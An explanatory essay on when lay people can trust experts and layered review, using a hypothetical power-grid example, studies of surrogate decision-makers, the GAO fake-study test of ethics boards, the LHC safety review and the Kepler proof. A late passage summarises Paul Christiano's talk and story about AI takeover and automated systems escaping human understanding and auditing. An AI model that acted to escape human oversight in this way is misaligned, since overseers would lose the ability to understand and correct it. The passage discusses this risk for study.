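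Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence a novice has. He argues that novices can sometimes check an expert's answer even if they couldn't have answered the question themselves, because some questions get easier with time. In 2000, only people with special knowledge could say whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, a driver who knows nothing about engines can tell whether a mechanic's repair worked.

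An expert's proven record can also support trust in people the expert trained or recommends. So the six engineers' shared background could count in their favor if graduates of their department have kept other grids running for decades.

A record of correct approvals is weaker evidence of expertise than a record of successful repairs. A mechanic who picks the right repair from hundreds of possibilities probably didn't guess. An engineer reviewing proposals only has to say yes or no, and if 70% of the proposals are good, an engineer who approves everything will be right 70% of the time. Goldman concedes that novices can only occasionally find out an expert's record. A juror, for instance, can't leave the courtroom to investigate the witnesses.

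In this example, the engineers' shared employer seems a bigger problem than their small number. One independent engineer with a long public record could give residents better reason for trust than all six employees.

People don't always use good evidence when they have it. Anderson found that American public opinion on climate change lagged behind the scientific consensus, which she blamed on irresponsible media, social circles divided by party, and people's tendency to distrust experts whose findings are inconvenient for their values. The third premise could still hold, because it requires people to have good reason to trust an intermediary, whether or not they actually trust one.

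### When to let the expert decide

Evidence of this kind rarely makes anyone certain, so a resident also needs to know how much trust is enough to hand over a decision. One traditional answer, called *Reflection*, is that deferring to an expert means adopting the expert's probabilities. If the engineer is 90% sure that a setting is safe, the resident should be 90% sure too.

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows that this fails for experts who doubt their own judgment. In a version of one of its models applied to the grid, one of two settings, A or B, is safer, and the resident thinks each is equally likely to be the safer one. If A is safer, the engineer will be 90% confident in A. If B is safer, she will be 80% confident in B. A resident who knows this and hears that she is 90% confident in A can be certain that A is safer, so he shouldn't copy her 90%.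 But he should still let her choose, because she will pick the safer setting either way.

Under a revised principle, *New Reflection*, the resident should adopt the opinion that the engineer would have if she learned that hers was the expert's opinion. This permits too much, because an engineer who is always 80% confident in the wrong setting would pass the test. If she learned which opinion the expert held, she could work out the right answer, just as the resident can, but every choice she actually makes will be wrong.

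Dorst and colleagues propose *total trust* instead. A principal totally trusts an expert if, for any quantity X and any number t,

E_π(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

Here π stands for the principal's probabilities, E_π for the principal's estimate and E(X) for the expert's estimate, whatever it turns out to be. If the principal learned only that the expert's estimate was at least t, the principal's own estimate would be at least t. It follows that the same holds with "at most" in place of "at least".

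Dorst and colleagues prove that a principal totally trusts an expert exactly when, for every decision, the principal expects to do at least as well by using the expert's probabilities to decide as by choosing any one option without them. They compare this to giving the expert power of attorney.

The choice between new rules and old ones shows why a resident who totally trusts an engineer can leave the decision to her. The engineer adopts the new rules if she expects them to be at least as good as the old ones, and otherwise refuses. If the resident totally trusts her, then on learning that she adopted the new rules, he would also expect them to be at least as good, and on learning that she refused, he would expect them to be no better. Either way, he expects to gain nothing by overruling her.

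Suppose a lay person doesn't totally trust an expert. For example, if he learned that she estimated the payoff of X to be at least 5, he would estimate it at only 3. Then he would not want her to choose for him between X and a sure payoff just below 5, because she would choose X whenever her estimate was at least 5, and in those cases he would expect the sure payoff to be better.

Total trust has to cover every quantity, not just the probability of each event. Dorst and colleagues construct a case with three possible outcomes, where a bet wins 29, loses 3 or loses 13. The principal trusts the expert about how likely every event is, even assuming some other event occurs. Every opinion the expert might hold favors the bet, yet the principal expects to lose 0.26 by taking it. So a resident could trust an engineer on every question about what is likely and still be right not to let the engineer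 decide.

Total trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. Goldman's five kinds of evidence are relevant to total trust because they help a lay person judge how accurate an expert is.

A lay person doesn't need to trust the engineer about everything. Dorst and colleagues proved their theorem for experts whom a principal trusts on all questions, and only conjectured that it holds for trust on a single topic. *Local Trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example. You think the chance of rain is 40%, and you know that a forecaster named Alice is slightly overconfident, so if she says 75%, you will believe 70%. You would still do better letting her bet for you than betting on your original 40%, and you could do better still by combining her forecast with what you know about her. Similarly,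 a regulator could rely on the engineers' analysis while correcting for their known optimism.

The theorem assumes that the expert supplies only the probabilities and judges each outcome by the principal's values. A real expert may weigh the outcomes differently. Suppose an engineer thinks new rules have a 90% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being harmful. Good rules are worth 10 to everyone, while harmful rules are worth −40 to the company and −400 to a ventilator user. Adopting the rules is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40, or 5, to the company, but −31 to the ventilator user. An engineer who uses the company's values could be honest and accurate about the probabilities and still make a choice that the ventilator user has good reason to reject.

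### What an engineer's approval is worth

Suppose the engineer does share the residents' values. As before, 70% of proposals are good and worth 10 each, and the other 30% are harmful and cost 40 each. She approves 90% of the good proposals and 5% of the harmful ones. The average value of following her is

0.7 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.05 × 40 = 6.3 − 0.6 = 5.7

The expert's approval raises the probability that a proposal is good from 70% to about 98%. Following her gets the residents most of the 7 that a perfect judge would achieve, whereas refusing every proposal is worth 0 and approving every proposal is worth −5.

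The expert could be much worse at her job and still be worth following. The residents would do better by following her than by refusing every proposal, as long as she approved fewer than 52.5% of the harmful ones. When the stakes are this low, they need only modest evidence that she is competent.

If a harmful proposal causes a loss of 400, following the same engineer is worth only 0.3. The break-even rate for letting through harmful proposals falls to 5.25%, barely above her actual rate of 5%. If she let through 6%, the residents would do better to refuse everything.

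| | Harm of 40 | Harm of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse every proposal | 0 | 0 |
| Approve every proposal | −5 | −113 |
| Follow the engineer | 5.7 | 0.3 |
| Highest share of harmful proposals she can approve before refusing everything is better | 52.5% | 5.25% |

The break-even error rate is 21 divided by the size of the harm, so if the harm is ten times worse, the tolerable error rate is ten times smaller. Limiting the harm is therefore as useful as finding a more accurate engineer. The regulator could try the rules in one district first, with backup power ready for anyone on a ventilator.

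If the regulator can't limit the harm, the residents need evidence that the engineer's error rate is very low. Suppose they test her on proposals they know to be harmful. If she rejects five in a row, they can be about 95% confident that her error rate is below 52.5%. To be equally confident that it is below 5.25%, they would need to see her reject 56 in a row. An engineer who approves 5% of harmful proposals would have about a 6% chance of doing that, so she would usually fail the test even though she is accurate enough.

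Finding 56 suitable proposals would also be hard. When the engineer rejects a real proposal, the company doesn't adopt it, so nobody learns for certain whether it would have done harm. The regulator could slip deliberately flawed proposals into her work, but that would test her only on flaws that someone had thought of.

The residents could instead look at what happened after she approved proposals. Suppose the company makes four proposals a year. The engineer who approves 5% of harmful proposals has about a 55% chance of going ten years without approving one, and an engineer who approves 10% has about a 30% chance. The better engineer is therefore less than twice as likely to have a clean ten-year record, even though following the less accurate one is worth −5.7 per proposal when the harm is 400.

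A good track record can give residents reason to trust an engineer with changes whose worst result is a fault she can repair. But when a rare mistake could kill someone, they would need to know her error rate far more precisely than they could learn from a decade of good results.

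## How well surrogates, ethics committees and expert panels judge

Like the grid's residents, people who rely on other intermediaries struggle to find out how often the intermediary is wrong. Researchers have come closest to measuring this for surrogates, who decide for patients unable to decide for themselves. A surrogate must usually work out what the patient would have chosen, and researchers can test this by asking patients while they are still well and comparing their answers with the surrogate's predictions.

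### Predicting a patient's wishes

Suppose a man is unconscious after a stroke. His doctor says that on a ventilator he has a one-in-five chance of living independently again, and will otherwise survive with severe brain damage. Two patients with that outlook could reasonably choose differently if one would be content in a nursing home and the other would rather die. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) note in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that such cases often have no medically superior option, so the decision depends on how the patient would weigh the outcomes. The doctor has to learn that from someone who knows the patient.

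In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler pooled 16 studies in which patients said whether they would want treatments such as ventilation in hypothetical scenarios, and their surrogates separately predicted the answers. According to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, more than 90% of the 151 scenarios involved treatment needed to save or sustain the patient's life. The surrogates were right 68% of the time across 19,526 pairs of answers from 2,595 patients and their surrogates. Surrogates chosen by patients were no more accurate than next of kin.

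Whether 68% is good depends on how predictable the patients were. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* describes a test of 200 patient-surrogate pairs. In a scenario offering a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment, surrogates predicted 96% of the answers correctly. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always guessed yes would have done slightly better. In a scenario about joining an experimental trial, surrogates' predictions were no better than chance.

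Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, compared what 667 Swiss adults aged 50 and over believed about their partners' wishes with what the partners said. Asked whether their partner would want to forgo life-prolonging treatment if doctors thought recovery unlikely, about 81% answered correctly, 8% were wrong and most of the rest said they had no idea. Nearly 95% of the people in the sample wanted to forgo it, so always guessing that answer would again have been right more often than the respondents were.

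On other questions, partners gave exactly the right answer as little as 35% of the time. This understates their accuracy, because many questions had four possible answers and choosing "important" instead of "very important" counted as wrong. Even when Meier and colleagues did not count such near misses as errors, 42% of respondents misjudged whether their partner cared about choosing where to die.

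More than 80% of the respondents thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. Those who claimed to know the wishes for medical treatment very well averaged about half a correct answer more on three questions than those who said they knew little. But a doctor who asks a wife whether she knows her husband's wishes will usually hear yes.

Some of surrogates' mistakes also lean in one direction. *End-of-life care values and treatment preferences among Japanese breast cancer patients* (Hara, Ajitomi and colleagues, 2026) matched 218 patients with 324 relatives and friends whom the patients had named to speak for them. When asked to predict what mattered to the patient, 52% of the surrogates chose a long life, compared with 37% of the patients. Only 52% of the surrogates predicted that she would care about not being a burden to her family, while 74% of the patients did.

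The same relatives and friends also said what care they would want the patient to have. About 55% wanted treatment to continue until they were satisfied with it, but only 30% of patients wanted that for themselves. This second gap is separate from errors in prediction, since a daughter may know that her mother would want to stop treatment and still be unable to tell the doctor.

The evidence that earlier discussion helps surrogates judge more accurately is mixed. Shalowitz and colleagues found no improvement in accuracy among surrogates who had discussed the patient's wishes. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, which tabulates studies involving dementia and similar conditions, includes a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which earlier discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy. In Hara and colleagues' sample, patients and families who had talked typically disagreed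 on six of 20 items, compared with seven for those who had not talked. Families who talk may also be closer to begin with, which could explain some of the difference.

All of these researchers had to ask people about hypothetical situations, and Earp and colleagues explain why nobody can do much better. An unconscious patient can't confirm a prediction, and neither can one who dies after doctors withhold treatment. A patient who recovers can say what she thinks now, but the illness may have changed her mind. So the 68% figure measures how well surrogates predict the answers of people who are healthy or at least competent. Their accuracy for patients who can't decide for themselves could be higher or lower.

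Some surrogates base their decisions on what is best for the patient rather than trying to predict what the patient would have chosen. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* describes interviews with 26 people who had decided for someone else. Twenty-one liked the idea of software that would estimate a patient's preferences. The other five said they would not use it, because they had decided based on what was best for the patient.

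Software that predicts patients' preferences now exists in an early form. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke and colleagues trained models on a survey of 1,811 Swiss adults and reached an accuracy of up to 70.6%. The models were better than people's partners at predicting whether those people would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The gain is real but modest, since 63% of Meier and colleagues' sample from the same survey wanted resuscitation, so always guessing yes would have been right 63% of the time.

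Earp and colleagues hope to improve on this by training a language model on the patient's own writings and records. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, replies that if those records show what the patient wanted, the family can read them, and if they don't, the model's answer will reflect what similar people want while appearing to be specific to the patient. This reply is persuasive when one email settles the matter, but weaker when the evidence consists of thousands of small remarks that no relative has time to read. Even a perfectly accurate model would lack standing to decide, for the reason DeGrazia and Millum gave about relatives who guess correctly.

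### How much leeway patients give

A one-in-three error rate is less serious if patients don't want their instructions followed exactly, and many don't. For *How Strictly Do Dialysis Patients Want Their Advance Directives Followed?*, Sehgal and colleagues (1992) interviewed 150 dialysis patients. They asked each patient whether they would want to continue dialysis if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease, and then how much leeway a doctor and surrogate should have to override that choice if doing so was in the patient's best interests. Thirty-nine percent would give no leeway, 19% a little, 11% a lot and 31% complete leeway.

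Kim, Kim and colleagues (2013), in *How Important Is 'Accuracy' of Surrogate Decision-Making for Research Participation?*, asked a similar question about medical research. They described four dementia studies, ranging from a drug trial to experimental brain surgery, to 503 people aged 50 and over living near Ann Arbor, Michigan. Depending on the study, 57% to 71% would let a close relative override their stated preference about taking part. Most of these would give only "some" leeway, and no more than 16% of the whole sample would give complete leeway. Among people who did not want to join a given study, 36% to 43% would still let a relative enroll them.

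People might say this without having thought about it, so Kim and colleagues invited 212 of them, chosen at random, to a day of talks and small-group discussion. The talks covered notorious abuses, including Nazi experiments and the Tuskegee syphilis study, which could easily have made people more cautious. Instead, the group became slightly more willing to give leeway in three of the four studies, and no less willing in the fourth. Only 29% of the eligible people whom the researchers contacted had agreed to take part. Still, inattention seems unlikely to explain the original answers.

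Leeway changes what counts as a mistake. If the latecomer says "get me the risotto, unless something else looks better," a friend who orders the lamb has still followed the instructions. Similarly, a patient who gives her son complete leeway has authorized his decision even if she would have chosen differently. Suppose surrogates misjudge a third of cases, 39% of patients allow no leeway, and the two are unrelated. Then only about one decision in eight would go against the wishes of a patient who allowed no leeway.

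However, this calculation is too generous to surrogates. Sehgal and colleagues asked about overriding a known instruction for the patient's good. A son who wrongly believes his mother wanted every possible treatment isn't knowingly overriding her wishes, and a mother who allowed "a little" leeway for hard cases may not have meant to excuse bad guesses. Leeway also can't excuse errors made for patients who refused to grant it, who are the most likely to feel wronged.

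Kim and colleagues recommend asking people both what they want and how much leeway they want to give their surrogates. The second question is easy to ask, and a surrogate can use the answer to decide whether to concentrate on the patient's exact words or on her welfare. The grid regulator can't collect individual instructions, because one set of rules has to serve everyone. It could still ask groups with unusual needs which outcomes they would refuse to compromise on. Ventilator users, for example, might let the engineers decide almost anything except how long their homes go without power.

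### A fake device and three ethics committees

An ethics committee checks that a study's risks are reasonable and that volunteers will be told about them, rather than predicting what a particular volunteer would choose. Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, invented a bad study to see whether it could win approval. Kutz (2009) reported the results to a House subcommittee in *Human Subjects Research*.

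The investigators made up a medical device that surgeons would implant in women to help them heal after an operation. They gave it false specifications, wrote a vague plan for testing it on people, and forged a medical license for the researcher in charge. They then sent the plan to three commercial review boards, chosen because they appeared to require less initial paperwork than other boards.

One board approved the study by seven votes to none. It asked for a simpler consent form and wrote in its minutes that the device was "probably very safe." The investigators had falsely told the board that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already cleared the device for sale, and the board took this as proof that nobody needed to assess the risk. The board could have checked the FDA's online database, which listed no such clearance. The study plan also mentioned safety tests on animals, but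 the board never asked to see the results.

A second board did ask for the animal results, and an employee later called the plan "junk." The third wanted a diagram of the surgical incisions. One of its members, who said he had reviewed studies there for 15 years, called the plan the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board." None of the three boards questioned the forged license. ProPublica later identified the board that approved the device as Coast IRB, of Colorado. Coast said it had thought the credentials of its distinguished members protected it well.

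The investigators also set up a fake review board, which had no medical expertise and used a mailbox as its office, and advertised it with the words "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a study involving surgery. The federal health department, HHS, registered the board and accepted it as the reviewer for the fake device company. Three HHS employees handled about 600 registrations and applications a month, and they did not check whether the information was true.

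The grid regulator could test its engineers in much the same way, but one approval out of three doesn't establish an error rate. Three boards are too few, the investigators chose them for their light paperwork, and a forged proposal tests a board's ability to detect fraud more than its judgment of honest proposals. GAO also never checked whether the second and third boards were right about the dangers they saw. But the approving board made a basic mistake, because anyone with an internet connection could have found out that the claim about the FDA was false.

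Boards also reach different decisions about the same genuine study. In *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (2006), Green, Lowery and colleagues describe submitting one study to 43 clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The study would only observe care. One site exempted it from review, 10 gave it a quick review, 31 sent it to the full board, and one rejected it as too risky. About three-quarters of the sites returned the application at least once, mostly for changes to the wording of the consent form.

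Some variation is defensible, because a board may know that its patients are unusually vulnerable. But local conditions are unlikely to explain a range from "no review needed" to "too dangerous to permit." At least one site must have judged the study badly, although we can't tell which one from the disagreement alone. Even if every site had agreed, they could all have been wrong.

### Why nobody knows whether ethics committees work

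GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) examines the whole US system, in which two federal offices oversee about 2,300 boards. The FDA inspected an average of 133 boards a year between 2010 and 2021. The Office for Human Research Protections, part of HHS, aimed for three or four routine inspections a year.

Inspectors check whether boards follow the rules. In 96% of the FDA's inspections they found nothing that called for regulatory action, and the most common failings in the FDA's formal letters were poor minutes and missing written procedures. The research protection office found violations by the board in 52% of its routine inspections, but it did too few for that figure to be a reliable guide to boards in general. Good records help an inspector reconstruct a decision, but they don't make the decision good. Coast's minutes, for example, recorded its mistake quite clearly.

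Neither office had tried to find out how well the boards protect volunteers. GAO attributed this partly to a lack of validated measures and partly to boards being only one of several safeguards. If nobody gets hurt in a trial, the board may have removed a danger, a careful researcher may have done so, or there may have been no danger.

Counting injuries misses much of what ethics boards are for, since a study can deceive its participants without physically harming them. A board could achieve a perfect safety record by rejecting every study, but patients would then miss out on treatments. Rejected studies rarely go ahead, so there is usually no way to check whether the board was right to reject them. A researcher could compare volunteers in reviewed and unreviewed trials, but federal rules forbid most trials without review, and few people would want to relax those rules for an experiment.

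GAO recommended that HHS bring people together to look for better measures, and suggested mock studies, audits by other boards, and surveys of volunteers. HHS held several meetings, where experts discussed four approaches. GAO has since closed the recommendation as implemented, but noted that HHS adopted no new way to measure the boards' effectiveness. As of December 2025, the system still had no measure of whether its boards protect people.

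Mock studies seem the most promising of these ideas, because their writers know what flaws they contain. If 50 boards each reviewed the same ten plans, with serious flaws hidden in five, HHS would learn how often boards catch those flaws and how often they reject sound research. A volunteer deciding whether to rely on a board's approval now has much less evidence, and the case for trusting boards rests mainly on their membership and procedures.

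### The physicists and the end of the world

The Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, smashes protons together at very high energies. Before CERN, the European laboratory that runs it, switched it on in 2008, some people feared that it might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. Others worried about *strangelets*, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more strangelets. The principals in this case were everyone on Earth, hardly any of whom could follow the physics.

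CERN asked a group of physicists to examine the danger from its collider. Their *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) relied on an argument that a lay person can mostly follow. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth for billions of years, some with more energy than the collider can produce. By the group's estimate, these collisions already amount to about 100,000 collider programs, and they have not destroyed the Earth.

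The Earth's survival of cosmic-ray collisions doesn't show that a slow black hole would be harmless. When a cosmic ray hits the Earth, whatever it creates keeps moving at close to the speed of light and might fly straight out the other side. Two protons that collide head-on in a particle accelerator could leave something slow enough for the Earth's gravity to trap.

Giddings and Mangano (2008) tried to close the gap by looking at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are so dense that they would stop even a fast-moving black hole. If such black holes could grow quickly enough to threaten the Earth, they would have destroyed some of these stars long ago, but astronomers can see very old ones. Standard theory also predicts that a microscopic black hole would evaporate almost at once. The CERN group found no basis for concern.

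Four of the group's five members worked at CERN, including Mangano, whose work on dead stars supplied a crucial step in the group's reasoning. CERN's scientific policy committee, made up of outside scientists, reviewed the report and endorsed it. Critics replied that outside particle physicists also wanted the collider to run. Johnson (2009), a law professor, argued in *The Black Hole Case* that judges who can't assess the physics could still ask whether conflicts of interest and an organization's culture had affected its assessment of the risk.

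One answer is that physicists live on the Earth too, so none of them would knowingly gamble with it. That is a good reason to think they were honest, but a weaker reason to think they looked as hard for a flaw as someone with nothing to gain would. Physicists also stood to benefit far more from the collider than a farmer in Bolivia did, and could reasonably accept a small risk that the farmer would refuse.

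The critics had trouble finding anyone better, because few people both understood the physics and had no stake in it. Publishing the argument helped by letting physicists in other fields criticize it. Paying a few of them to do so would have helped even more.

### When the argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, used the collider to illustrate a more general problem, which would remain even if every reviewer were independent. When experts calculate that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, that figure holds only if their argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then the overall chance of disaster is

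P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The experts' calculation gives P(X | A), the chance of disaster if they are right. The second half of the formula covers the possibility that they are wrong. Suppose their argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of disaster is one in 10,000. The second half comes to one in 10 million, which is 100 times the risk the experts calculated. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths rises from eight to about 800.

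One in 1,000 isn't a pessimistic guess at how often scientific arguments are flawed. Journals regularly retract papers, and many flawed papers stay in print because nobody has noticed the flaw. Ord and colleagues distinguish mistakes in the underlying theory, in the model that applies it to the case, and in the calculation. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test went wrong because of a mistake in the model. Its designers assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would play almost no part in the reaction. Instead, it made the explosion more than twice as powerful as they had predicted, and fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

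A flaw in the safety argument doesn't make disaster likely. If someone found a mistake in the reasoning about white dwarfs, physicists would still have no particular reason to expect a black hole to destroy the Earth. The risk therefore depends on P(X | not A), the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed, which nobody can reliably estimate. If that probability is one in a billion, the possibility of a flaw adds almost nothing to the risk. Ord and colleagues concluded only that the collider's safety report should not settle the question, not that the collider was dangerous.

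The collider's years of running without disaster are only weak evidence that the experts judged its safety well, for the same reason that a clean ten-year record is weak evidence of a grid engineer's skill. And if the collider had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to record the failure.

A second argument helps far more, provided it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. If two arguments each have a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In the example above, this reduces the second half of the formula to one in 10 billion, well below the calculated risk. The CERN group's case was fairly strong in this respect, because the prediction that black holes evaporate doesn't depend on how many old stars astronomers can see.

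The grid's safety panel would face the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose it reports a one-in-a-million chance each year that the new rules will black out the whole region. If there is a 1% chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake, and a 1% yearly chance of such a blackout if it does, the real figure is about one in 10,000. More precise calculations from the same analysis would hardly change that. A second team using a different method could bring the figure down to about two in a million, but only if it built its own model of the grid.

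## Whether several layers of review add up to understanding

Two teams with separate models would give the safety panel better reason to believe its blackout figure, but each team might still understand only part of the control rules. The fourth premise is that layers of review can together provide enough understanding for the decision, even though no single reviewer has all of it.

Whether several layers of review add up to understanding depends on how the reviewers divide the job. If one engineer reads and follows the entire analysis, the other layers are extra protection, and the argument doesn't need the premise that layers add up. In large projects, engineers more often split up the analysis while a chief engineer keeps track of how the parts fit together, though sometimes nobody does.

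Suppose one group of engineers decides how power stations should respond when a storm damages a line, assuming the line will disconnect within a fifth of a second. Another group sets the disconnection time at half a second, so that lines don't disconnect over harmless flickers. Both groups have done careful work, but together their settings could black out a city. A chief engineer who asks each group what it expects from the other will notice that the numbers don't match, even if she couldn't redo either group's calculations.

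The connections between parts can be easier to understand than the parts themselves, but there may be a great many of them. Ten parts form 45 pairs, and 100 parts form 4,950. A chief engineer can cope with that many only if most parts have little to do with one another, or if the designers have written down what each part needs from the rest.

### Twelve referees and a pile of oranges

Mathematicians ran into this problem with a question about stacking balls. In 1611, the astronomer Johannes Kepler asserted that no arrangement packs equal balls more tightly than the pyramid grocers use for oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998.

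*The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, 2024) outlines the proof, which divides space so that it only has to consider one ball and its immediate neighbors. The neighbors form a network, and any packing tighter than the pyramid would have to contain a network with a long list of special properties. One computer program lists every network with those properties. Other programs then show, one network at a time, that real balls can't form it. If the first program missed a network, the proof would be incomplete even if the other programs made no errors.

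The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture to twelve referees. The code, with its inputs and outputs, took up three gigabytes, and *Does the proof stack up?* (Szpiro, 2003) reported that inspecting all of it would have been impossible. The referees instead ran consistency checks and reconstructed the thinking behind each step. In 2003 they said they were 99% certain the proof was correct. According to Cambridge University Press's *Proving the Kepler Conjecture*, they had checked many parts carefully and found no errors, but did not have the time or energy to verify everything. Hales writes that they "became exhausted and quit." The journal published the full proof nearly eight years after he submitted it.

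The referees' verdict was more useful than many approvals because they admitted that they hadn't finished. There was too much material to check, even for good mathematicians, so a thirteenth referee would hardly have removed the remaining doubt. A 1% doubt about how best to stack oranges does little harm. For the grid, however, a 1% chance of a serious mistake in the analysis raised the estimated risk of a region-wide blackout a hundredfold.

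### A proof that nobody had to hold in mind

Frustrated by the delay, Hales started a project called Flyspeck to produce a *formal proof*, which spells out every step in enough detail for a computer to check. The project took about 20 work-years and ended in 2014 with roughly half a million lines of code.

The main groups worked in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi. They shared a set of definitions and lemmas (intermediate results the proof needed) and a top-level argument deriving the main theorem from the lemmas. Anyone could prove a lemma by any method. A contributor in Hanoi could prove one about angles without understanding the search for networks that the Munich group was verifying. The software checked the lemmas and the steps from them to the theorem.

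Combining the parts still caused trouble. Contributors brought in material from different proof systems, which left the project with three subtly different versions of its basic library for handling lists. Hales recalls that "the anarchy was barely controlled." But a proof checker accepts only valid steps, so within one system a mismatch like this will usually stop a proof rather than end up in it. The grid engineers have no comparable check to catch the mismatch between their two disconnection times.

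At least three groups, including an anonymous referee, ran all the checks. Mark Adams also transferred the main part of the proof to a second proof-checking program. That probably added more assurance than another run of the first program would have, because a bug in the first program could have given everyone who used it the same wrong result.

One piece of understanding remained for people to supply. Software can confirm that a proof establishes a certain formula, but someone has to judge whether the formula expresses what Kepler meant. The team therefore kept the formula short. For any packing of balls of radius 1, there is a number c such that, for every r of at least 1,

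N(r) ≤ πr³/√18 + cr²

Here N(r) is the number of balls whose centers lie within distance r of a fixed point. After dividing both sides by r³, the left side is roughly the share of space that the balls fill, and the right side is π/√18, or about 0.74, plus c/r, which approaches zero as r grows. A mathematician can confirm in a few minutes that this is Kepler's claim, although twelve referees could not finish checking the original proof after years of work.

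Hales also made the proof easier to check. The revised text at one point reached nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would grow to 1,000. Then in 2007 Christian Marchal introduced a different way of dividing up space, which made the text much shorter but the computer calculations longer. Each week Hales asked himself whether it would help more to improve the proof or to formalize the version he had, and until shortly before the end he decided to improve it.

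Instead of adding reviewers, a grid regulator can likewise send back an unreadable proposal and ask for one in separate parts, each with a written list of how it depends on the others. The resulting rules might waste a little power, but somebody could check them.

A computer check would prove less about the grid than it did about Kepler's conjecture. It could show that the rules keep the voltage within certain limits if the engineers' equations describe the grid correctly. It couldn't show that the equations are correct, and the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb went wrong because they relied on a mistaken model. It also couldn't show that the limits are right for someone on a ventilator.

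### From the engineers to the public

People who will never see the equations have a role in deciding what the rules should achieve. They may still understand enough to do this if each group in the chain understands some of what its neighbor does.

The control engineers understand the analysis. The regulator's energy specialists couldn't have produced it, but they know enough to ask what happens in a heat wave and to notice a vague answer. Legislators can't follow the heat-wave modeling, but they can understand the specialists' explanation that the new rules would make blackouts rarer but longer. Residents can understand that too, and a ventilator user whose battery lasts four hours will see at once why longer blackouts matter.

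This kind of overlap can preserve the information needed for a decision while losing most of the detail. A legislature can choose between frequent short blackouts and rare long ones without knowing how a relay works. But it has to know that it faces this choice, and the engineers may not have thought of it as a choice until someone asked.

But each group hears only what the group before it thought worth passing on. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017), a paper on public oversight of AI, describes the journalist Walter Lippmann's view of how the public can check the use of power despite knowing little about most policies. In his account, the public relies on assessments that "disagreeing experts, pundits and journalists" have made digestible. The disagreement is important because legislators who heard only one set of specialists explain the grid rules would have trouble noticing what the explanation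 left out.

Overlap also can't supply understanding that nobody in the chain has. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that most people already don't understand most things. On a tour of an Amazon warehouse, Christiano would not know what was going on, but would trust that someone had reasons for it. As AI systems take over more decisions, there may be no human who knows the reasons. Christiano did not think this was inherently bad, but expected that people would then have to judge the systems' decisions by their results.

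Christiano's short story *Another (outer) alignment failure story* imagines where that could lead. People respond to fraud by auditing the auditors and installing more cameras, which works for a while. Eventually investigators can take a factory apart, follow a piece of machinery along the supply chain and still not know what it is for. Some automated auditors find no problem, while more suspicious ones always find a problem that they can't explain. Christiano wrote the story as an outcome worse than he expected, but it still illustrates how a system could be open to inspection without anyone understanding how its parts work together. More inspectors would not help, because they would find more parts without learning how those parts fit together.

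Even when the engineers understand the rules, it isn't obvious that residents should trust them just because a trusted intermediary does. A resident might trust her legislator to weigh costs fairly, and the legislator might trust the safety panel because it seems well run. For this to give the resident good reason to trust the engineers, the legislator must also be good at choosing panels and the panel must be good at choosing engineers, and the legislator's fairness in weighing costs is little evidence of either.

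Conditions also tend to get lost between layers of review. The engineers might write that the rules are safe as long as the backup batteries at the substations are fully charged. The panel reports that the engineers found the rules safe, and the regulator tells the legislature that the rules are safe. If each of these three handovers has a 10% chance of losing an important condition, the chance that it is missing by the end is 27%.

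### Reasons that anyone in the chain can check

A written record can prevent some of this loss. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) is mainly about people who delegate work to AI agents, but its argument fits any chain of reviewers. People who receive only an approval learn nothing from it about the decision and have to trust every intermediary that relayed it. If the recorded reason comes with the approval, anyone in the chain who is entitled to examine it can do so. A clerk at the regulator who finds the engineers' note about batteries can call the substations without relying on the panel's summary.

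Review can improve without every layer becoming expert, because some ways of checking a reason take less expertise than others. Lumbroso distinguishes reasons that a reader can understand, reasons stated so that a reader can challenge them, and reasons that a reader can test against what happens. A legislator could read the battery condition and ask who makes sure the batteries are charged, but it would take a technician to measure them.

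To make reasons testable, Lumbroso proposes that each important decision state what would have reversed it. An engineer might write that she would have rejected the rules if the batteries covered less than two hours of peak demand. If nobody can find or work out such a condition, an outsider cannot tell the decision from *rubber-stamping*, which Lumbroso defines as approval that would have been given whatever the proposal contained.

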